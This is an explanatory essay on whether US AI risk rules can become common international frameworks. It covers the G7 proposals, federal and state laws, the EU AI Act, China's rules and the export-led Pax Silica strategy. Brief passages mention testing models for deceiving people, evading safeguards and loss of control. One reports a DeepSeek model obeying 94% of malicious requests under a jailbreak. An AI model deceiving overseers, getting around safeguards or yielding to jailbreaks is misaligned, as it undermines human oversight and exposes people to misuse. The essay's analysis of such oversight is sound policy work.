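# Can the United States turn its AI risk rules into common international frameworks?

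## What AI risk rules are, who makes them, and where frontier AI is built

An AI risk rule is a law, standard or commitment on how developers must test, report on, secure or limit AI models. Governments and companies have written many such rules since 2023. The most contested ones concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build nearly all of these models, and some of the companies' leaders argue that the United States should therefore lead in writing rules for everyone, but other governments have their own rules and plans.

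Both efforts were visible on 17 June 2026, at a lunch during the G7 summit of large industrial democracies in Évian, France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing standards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Nobody agreed to anything binding. On the same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization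 (WAICO). Meanwhile, the European Union finished revising the timetable of its own AI law.

### What countries can share

A common framework is a set of rules that several countries share. It can consist of shared terms, shared tests or shared binding limits, and people who call for "global AI rules" can mean any of these. Each requires governments to give up more freedom than the one before.

Countries that share terms use the same vocabulary, principles or reporting forms. For example, the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced principles, a voluntary code of conduct for developers and a framework for companies to report how they manage risk.

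Shared tests go further, because each country accepts the results. Regulators already do this for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration and its European counterparts rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, which spares many plants a second visit. Trade lawyers use the term mutual recognition for agreements in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates. The two sides can keep different laws, so long as each trusts the other's inspectors. Frontier AI has no equivalent. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts from all regions, found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions. Altman's forum would be a step towards them. Even with a trusted test, governments would still face the hardest decision, which is whether to allow a model's release. Two governments could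 accept the same finding that a model helps amateurs break into computer networks, and one might block its release while the other allows it.

Shared binding limits would settle that decision too. The nearest example in AI is the EU's AI Act, a single law that binds 27 countries, bans some uses of AI and lets regulators impose fines. The EU could pass it because its members already shared a legislature and a court. No agreement sets such limits on frontier models for both the United States and China.

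Rules can also spread without an agreement between governments. In de facto diffusion, companies follow a rule even in countries that have not enacted it. Apple moved its new iPhones to the USB-C port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU law on common chargers. In de jure diffusion, other governments copy the rule into their own law, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection act modelled closely on the EU's. De facto diffusion is quick, but it lasts only as long as one global product is cheaper or simpler than several local ones. Copying a law takes years, but it gives the second country its own regulator and penalties.

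A standards body, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) or the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), writes agreed technical or safety specifications and can contribute to either route. In ISO, expert committees draft a text, and national members comment on it and then vote, with one vote per country whatever the size of its industry. Following the resulting standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it. The AI Act gives standards legal weight by presuming that a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems complies with the matching parts of the Act. Despite its name, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federal body that evaluates frontier models, and foreign governments have no vote in it.

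### Where the strongest models come from

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so the location of the machines is a reasonable first measure of where frontier AI is built. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15% was in China, and 10% was in the rest of the world. These shares exclude undisclosed clusters and are based on where the machines are, which is not always where their users are.

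Model production is less concentrated in the United States than computing power is. By the panel's figures, US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. China accounted for about a third of the models with a much smaller share of the known computing power. But "notable" is a broad category, and the American lead is clearer among the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The November 2026 ranking fits that pattern. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini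 4 Neon third. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

This makes the United States the main host country, meaning the country whose law reaches the companies that develop frontier models. That reach matters because private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025 and, as the panel observes, therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. The US government used this power on 12 June, five days before the Évian lunch, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company switched both off worldwide, as The Next Web reported. Users in countries that had no part in the decision also lost access. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

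The US position is weaker further down the supply chain. The United Nations panel lists three stages at which a single company holds 80% or more of the world market, and only one of those companies, the chip designer Nvidia, is American. The other two are ASML, in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, which manufactures those chips.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, leave a larger gap. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot recall them, and the panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none". *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese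 company Moonshot AI, which lagged by 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The measure also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best systems in existence.

Other measurements show somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. In hacking skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Individual releases can come closer than the average. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its launch, scored below only Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

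On the scale that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Washington put under export controls in June. Less than five months after that order, anyone could download a stronger general-purpose model from a company outside the direct reach of US law. Overall scores are a loose guide to danger, and the longer lag in hacking suggests that the abilities that worry governments spread more slowly. Still, when a rule binds only American developers, a comparable model seems to become available elsewhere within months.

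### The rules in force or agreed in December 2026

| Rule | Maker | Binding on developers? | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US president | No | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| White House accord | US administration and six companies | No | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| SB 53 | California | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Yes | In force from 1 January 2027 |
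| SB 315 | Illinois | Yes | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| AI Act | European Union | Yes | In stages since February 2025; most high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Generative AI measures and labelling rules | China | Yes | In force since August 2023 and September 2025 |

Washington's two instruments are both voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process, and developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing or mandatory clearance. Tanner and colleagues point out that it also does not make clear what the 30 days are for. It does not directly mention testing, and it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, with only a consultative role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent. CAISI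 has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and nobody has explained how the two arrangements fit together. The June export controls, by contrast, rested on existing law, and Anthropic had to comply.

The White House accord is a set of promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as the accord's main elements. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

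The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of January the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, is not one of the six companies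 in the accord.

Binding American rules on frontier developers come mostly from the states, so a foreign parliament that wanted to copy American AI risk law would find more to copy in state law than in federal law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which neither of the other laws requires. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to demand them.

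The AI Act is the broadest of the binding texts, and only some of its duties have been delayed. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or loan requests, by 16 months. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. That chapter presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which frontier models exceed. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Fines under this chapter can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

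China has no single AI statute, but it has had binding AI rules for longer than most countries. Its interim measures on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Later rules require providers to label AI-generated content. The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* cites these rules to challenge the assumption that global governance must start from rules made by the United States and its allies. That is a fair point, but the interim measures deal largely with content and with services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not govern how people elsewhere use downloaded models such as Kimi.

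## The case for US-led risk standards

The case for letting the United States write the first version of common AI risk rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. US law reaches the companies that develop nearly all frontier models.
2. Those companies and US government agencies hold much of the knowledge that good tests require.
3. Other countries want to use the models, and foreign developers want to sell in the US market.
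4. A test that the United States adopts can therefore become the test that other countries use.

Suppose the US government required every frontier model to pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. American developers would have to comply, and so would a South Korean developer that wanted American customers. The South Korean government could then pay for its own test or accept the American result. Accepting the result would be cheaper and, if the American test was good, about as safe, and nobody would need to negotiate a treaty.

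The premise about US law is the least disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, builds on it most directly, arguing that the political systems in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its development and use. On knowledge, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points to American expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers need that help because some of the information needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons is secret. But the knowledge is not only American, as the blueprint also mentions US companies' partnership with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The American expertise is not secure either, since CAISI had no head in early November, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

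The advocates differ most over what would make other countries follow. Hassabis relies mainly on the US market, Altman on foreign demand for the models, and Amodei on demand for both models and chips.

### What the leaders heard at Évian

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei put their ideas to heads of government at the G7 lunch on 17 June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official as saying that Altman was the first chief executive to speak. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) quotes excerpts released by OpenAI, in which Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body working in "close cooperation with the international democratic community", as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer,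 but make it enforceable* (2026). Amodei asked the countries not to splinter. He also named areas for cooperation, including structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China, according to CNBC's anonymous sources, cited by The Next Web.

Two unnamed people told CNBC that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Carney's office did not immediately respond. The OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and whose recommendations do not bind its members. If that is right, Carney may have been agreeing to something much looser than a binding American test.

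Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described "a coalescing" of countries and businesses around the idea of a forum, and said that leaders from outside the United States accepted that the country "certainly could play the lead role". This is thin evidence of support, because it comes from a company that wanted the forum and from people who would not give their names, and agreeing that the United States could lead does not commit anyone to follow. The summit's other business also suggests a modest result. Tanner and colleagues list its main AI subjects as child safety, supply-chain security, incident sharing and infrastructure, and do not include common tests.

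### Hassabis's plan for a testing body

Hassabis gives the most detailed design for a testing body in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argues that the United States is well placed to take the first step because of its economic and technical standing. It could set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

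Hassabis's body would also have federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of its money would probably come from industry, because it would need to hire leading researchers and pay for enough computing power to test large models.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and the organisation that built it would become a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Executive Order 14409. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security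 tests.

Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the assessment had met that standard, although this decision would make a voluntary review mandatory. The body could also tighten the system later, and even coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The tests would keep changing, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help design the early ones, since they know their models best. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them private, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer.

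The requirement could apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. A French company with American customers would need its model to pass the American test, and would then have little reason to build a different one for Japan, so the standard would spread by de facto diffusion. The method is weaker against a company that doesn't need American customers, and weaker still against open weights. Washington could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese open-weight model that failed the test, but it could not stop a user in Brazil from downloading the model from a server outside the United States.

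In his essay, Hassabis says little about what foreign governments would do. He calls the American effort "a strong starting point" for international standards and hopes it would lead to a consensus. But he gives other governments no seat on the body and no vote on its tests, so a country that accepted the results would depend on an organisation it could not change.

### Altman's offer of access

Altman's proposed forum changed in the two weeks after the lunch at Évian. There, according to an OpenAI briefing, the forum was to set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis and serve as a "venue for cooperation among nations". On 1 July, Altman described it in the *Financial Times* as "US-led". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that it would now make the technology available to countries and companies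 that "participate and follow the rules".

That clause about access gives the forum something to withhold. A country that broke the rules or refused to join could lose the best American models. This access leverage works on governments as well as developers. Hassabis's test would pose no threat to a government with no AI industry, but its hospitals and banks might depend on American models. The offer also has a benefit for such a government. Lehane told reporters at Évian that common standards could help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", and other countries had reason to value that after the previous week's export controls.

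Only the US government, however, can guarantee a forum's members access to US models. OpenAI can offer its models to every member, but the Commerce Department can still forbid the export. The forum would therefore need the US government to limit its own freedom to cut members off, which is a larger concession than agreeing to chair meetings.

Altman's forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts, and would act as a check on the labs, whose commercial rivalry can lead to "unsafe racing". Altman has long looked for precedents, and in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) he named the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government established in 1998 and which coordinates internet addresses worldwide. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question,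 because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. An inspector can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but would struggle to detect a lab secretly training a model.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, repeats the company's call for the United States to lead. It proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, notes that the call covers self-improving AI systems as well as frontier models in general. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, reports that the proposal came just after talks between the United States and China.

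Two days later, Altman called for global standards before the UN Security Council, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. China holds a permanent seat on the council. In June, Lehane had spoken of a forum for "the different democratic countries", so OpenAI seems to have widened its audience, though it still wanted Washington in charge.

OpenAI also makes American leadership conditional on credible standards at home, a condition the four-step argument leaves out. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that the United States must establish such standards "if it is going to lead internationally". OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* likewise asks Congress for national standards as a foundation for international ones. The United States currently has no mandatory federal test for other countries to adopt.

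### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that testing of frontier models should be compulsory from the beginning. He compares the models to aircraft and proposes a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

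The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Without such limits, an administration could use a safety test to punish a company it disliked.

This plan differs from Hassabis's in its choice of threshold. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so under Amodei's threshold it would know early that the rules apply. Hassabis's benchmarks could classify a model only after it existed, but they would catch a small, efficient model that a computing threshold would miss. This matters for an international rule because developers with fewer chips have more reason to build efficient models.

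The essay's section on geopolitics proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate the testing rules. Members would also share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse, for example by terrorists seeking biological weapons. Members would defend each other with AI, align their approval of new medicines and cooperate on unemployment. They would have to reject the use of AI for repression.

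Amodei wants the advantages of joining the coalition and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily. Countries "less naturally aligned" with the founders could join later if they met its standards, and ideally every country would. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. In the previous section's terms, Amodei is asking for shared, or at least compatible, tests and leaving binding limits to each national government.

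This plan uses more forms of leverage than Altman's, because members would get chips, defence and medicines as well as models. Washington could act alone on model releases, but Amodei asks for a coalition because the United States cannot control the chip supply chain without its Dutch and Taiwanese partners. Those partners could ask for a say in the rules in return.

Anthropic's May paper on 2028 describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls on chips and stops distillation attacks, in which developers use fraudulent accounts to collect a rival model's outputs and train their own models on them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028, which gives democracies time to set rules and Washington leverage with Beijing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through lower-cost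 markets, giving China influence over them. Authoritarian governments then shape the rules.

To support its confidence in the American position, Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites safety records as part of its case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

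In the paper, the power to set rules depends on the size of the American lead, which is a stricter condition than hosting the developers. On capability, December 2026 looks more like the second future, because Chinese models still trail by only months. This narrow gap does not refute the paper's forecast, which is for 2028 and depends on policies that Washington has only partly adopted. But the United States does not yet seem to have the leverage the paper describes.

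### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have meanwhile begun to build a testing body themselves. On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Six days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early 2027.

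Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the administration. As of late September, nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. It appears not to have launched by early December.

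The companies also modeled this proposal on FINRA, but without federal oversight the resemblance is slight, because an AI company could leave the Authority and keep selling its models, which a broker who leaves FINRA cannot do with shares sold to the public. The change also removes the part of Hassabis's plan that would reach foreign developers. If US law does not require a pass before sale, a developer in Paris or Hangzhou does not need one unless large customers start to require it.

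The Authority may also be too late to certify the first auditors. Six companies have promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose them before the Authority can certify any. The Information did not name three of the six, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, among the Authority's founders.

Congress could still supply the missing legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress on 4 December: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Any of the three would come closer to Amodei's plan than the Authority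 does. Until one passes, an American testing standard would have to rely only on its reputation to spread.

### Company influence over the rules

The proposals are open to the charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Under Hassabis's plan, the labs would provide most of the money and help design the first tests. They could also gain from strict rules, since a test that costs millions of dollars is a small expense for Google but a serious one for a new competitor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks in its headline who chooses the watchdogs. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

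To answer such objections, Hassabis would put independent experts on the board, move to private tests that the labs had not seen, and exempt every model below the frontier. Amodei would leave the government to decide whether to block a release. Lehane argues that the present arrangement is worse because frontier labs now largely set their own rules, and that public standards with independent checks would take away some of that power.

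The exemption is a good answer to the worry about small competitors, at least until one of them reaches the frontier. Lehane's point is also fair compared with having no outside checks. But most of these answers assume that a government oversees the tester, and no government would oversee the Authority. This problem is more serious for an international standard than for a domestic one, because a government in Berlin or Delhi would have to trust a tester that is funded by the companies it tests and whose failures no public agency has a duty to correct.

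Company influence could also affect what the rules cover. In the Brookings article, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the executives wanted above all to avoid different rules in different countries. One set of rules lets a company sell one product everywhere. Wheeler calls this a legitimate business concern and compares it with the companies' objections to conflicting US state laws. OpenAI's federal blueprint fits the comparison because, according to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would write several state laws into federal law and stop the states from making their own. The three proposals now before Congress, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place.

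Uniform rules can be good rules even when their supporters share an interest in them. Amodei argues that international coordination would make safety policies more effective as well as less burdensome for industry, and a regulator in a small country could benefit greatly from tests it could never afford to develop. Wheeler worries that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Wheeler therefore wants the G7 to accept the offer but have governments and civil society help write the standards, and to make the standards enforceable, as the international rules against money laundering are in practice.

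Wheeler's position on enforcement is close to Amodei's and to the later stage of Hassabis's plan. They disagree mainly about scope, because Wheeler also wants standards for how AI companies treat competitors and customers, including access to computing power for other developers and audits of company conduct. These rules might do more for the public than a test for hacking skills, but governments would find them much harder to agree on. Governments that differ over competition policy can still agree that a model should not help anyone make a pathogen, and a short list of dangers is easier to turn into a test. Starting with a narrow test seems the better route to a common framework, so long as governments do not treat it as a substitute for their other AI laws.

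### States outside the coalition

A coalition of democracies would leave out China, the second-largest producer of frontier AI and the source of the strongest open-weight model. Attackers can use a Chinese model against an American hospital, whatever rules the United States has signed. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI.

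Amodei replies that a coalition can start small and grow as the benefits of membership draw others in. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions, and would make governments reluctant to restrain them.

The warning about a close race is persuasive, but the claim about bargaining is harder to accept. A country that is far behind has reason to fear that safety rules would keep it there permanently, and it may prefer to catch up first. Beijing would have particular reason to distrust Amodei's coalition, which would write the safety tests while also trying to deny China chips. Hassabis's plan avoids some of this difficulty because it would judge Chinese and American models by the same benchmarks and does not depend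 on keeping chips from anyone. China would probably find the safety tests easier to accept if they were separate from the contest over chips, but Washington would then have less to offer or withhold in return.

The founders would also have limited time. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Comparable models already appear beyond the reach of US law within months. Amodei's plan would admit other countries gradually, which would probably take years.

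## The US administration's case for leading through exports without global rules

The Trump administration also wants the United States to lead in AI, but it does not want an international body to write or enforce the rules. It would rather have other countries use American chips, cloud services and models, so that American practice becomes the world's default without a treaty or a vote. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, delivered the American message at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House later summarized part of that message as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

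### Why the administration rejects global rules

Officials most often cite growth as their reason. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, the Associated Press (2025) reported, and the United States stayed out of a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed. Kratsios favours sector-by-sector regulation, saying it "best allows adoption", according to MeriTalk. Under this approach, the agency that already checks medical devices would also check diagnostic software, and a country would not need a general AI law. This is sensible for most software but suits frontier models less well, because a model that can help someone grow a virus or attack a power grid is dangerous before anyone uses it in a particular sector.

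Officials also distrust the bodies that would govern AI. In June 2026 Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the United Nations and in WAICO, China's new organisation, as quoted in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had complained more specifically that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Washington has some reason to worry, because American companies would bear most of the cost of a global rule on frontier models, yet the United States has one vote among 193 in the UN General Assembly.

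Landau's alternative relies on private companies. "Governments didn't build the frontier of technology here," Landau said. "Our companies did." The American "stack" to be sold abroad under the Action Plan includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The argument is that if most of the world's hospitals and ministries use that stack, they will follow American standards whatever an international committee decides.

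### The export programme

On the day the Action Plan appeared, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of computing hardware, models and applications. The department reviews the proposals with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office, and an interagency group then helps the chosen companies find foreign partners, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

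At the India summit, Kratsios added support for countries that buy American AI. The Atlantic Council lists new financing through the World Bank and two American lenders, a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help countries use AI in public services, and a national champions initiative to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies into the American stack. The national champions initiative responds to a common fear that a country that buys American AI will never have its own AI industry.

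This is a large change from the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

### How a product can carry a rule

Suppose Kenya's health ministry buys a package under the programme. It gets Nvidia chips in a Nairobi data centre, an American company's cloud service, and a model that answers nurses' questions.

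The model's default settings can limit risk abroad. Its developer has trained it to refuse some requests, such as help with making a dangerous virus, and it refuses them in Nairobi just as it does in Ohio. But the developer chooses these limits unless American law requires them, and if the ministry had downloaded an open-weight model instead, its engineers could have trained the refusals away.

The ministry's programmers then write software that sends questions to the model in the format it accepts. Technical interfaces like this provide only compatibility, because they govern how a program asks for an answer, not which answers are dangerous. They also make it expensive to change suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment, in its 2025 case for promoting American AI abroad, points out that a country that switches needs new infrastructure, new software and newly trained staff.

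Terms of use can impose risk rules on customers. A contract might forbid a government ministry to use an AI model for surveillance, and a company that hosts the model can look for violations and close the account. However, the company enforces its own contract, can rewrite it, and loses money whenever it cuts off a customer.

Security requirements have the most legal force, because Washington can make them a condition of an export licence. It can require the data centre to screen its customers and prove that the chips have not gone to a third country. Carnegie wanted the United States to ask buyers to adopt data centre security standards, match US export controls and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. Some foreign companies are already adapting. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet the compliance demands of Pax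 Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). These are risk rules, but they deal with theft and diversion, so a secure data centre can still run a model that nobody has tested for its ability to help with a cyberattack.

The ministry will also depend on the supplier for updates. When a developer adds a safeguard to a model it hosts, every customer gets it at once, far faster than through any treaty. This dependence also lets the supplier or its government withhold the service. Carnegie counts this as an advantage of selling cloud access, which Washington could restrict if it needed to.

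Exports can spread limits and security measures, but only for the products that Americans sell. If a Chinese company or a local start-up offers a Kenyan ministry a rival model, the American export package doesn't oblige that developer to test it or report accidents. The package also gives Kenya no way to check the American developer's tests. And exports can only spread rules that already exist in the United States. Because federal testing is still voluntary, the limits that reach Kenya would mostly be company policy, along with whatever California and New York require.

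### Pax Silica and "innovation sovereignty"

Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of the export policy. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU kept its AI Act, so membership evidently does not require giving up binding AI rules.

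The declaration requires little of its signatories. In the text on the Government of Lithuania's website, they recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and declare a shared vision of economic partnership. According to Stanciuc (2026), *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, members get access to joint investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate export controls. In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the offer of American technology to trusted partners did not yet have licensing requirements.

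Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, described more demanding terms in January, when he said that partners, including those in the Gulf, would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", as quoted in MEXC's *US will 'trust but verify' in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). The administration is thus willing to impose strict rules on other countries to protect American technology, but it objects to rules that an international body would impose on American developers.

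At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 June, Helberg presented a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (the "AI opportunity statement"), which thirty-five countries signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is softer. It says the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems", and that they will explore exporting their AI stack together. As a common framework, it provides only some shared terms, because the signatories do not promise to repeal or refuse any law and do not agree on a test, a reporting duty or a limit for frontier models.

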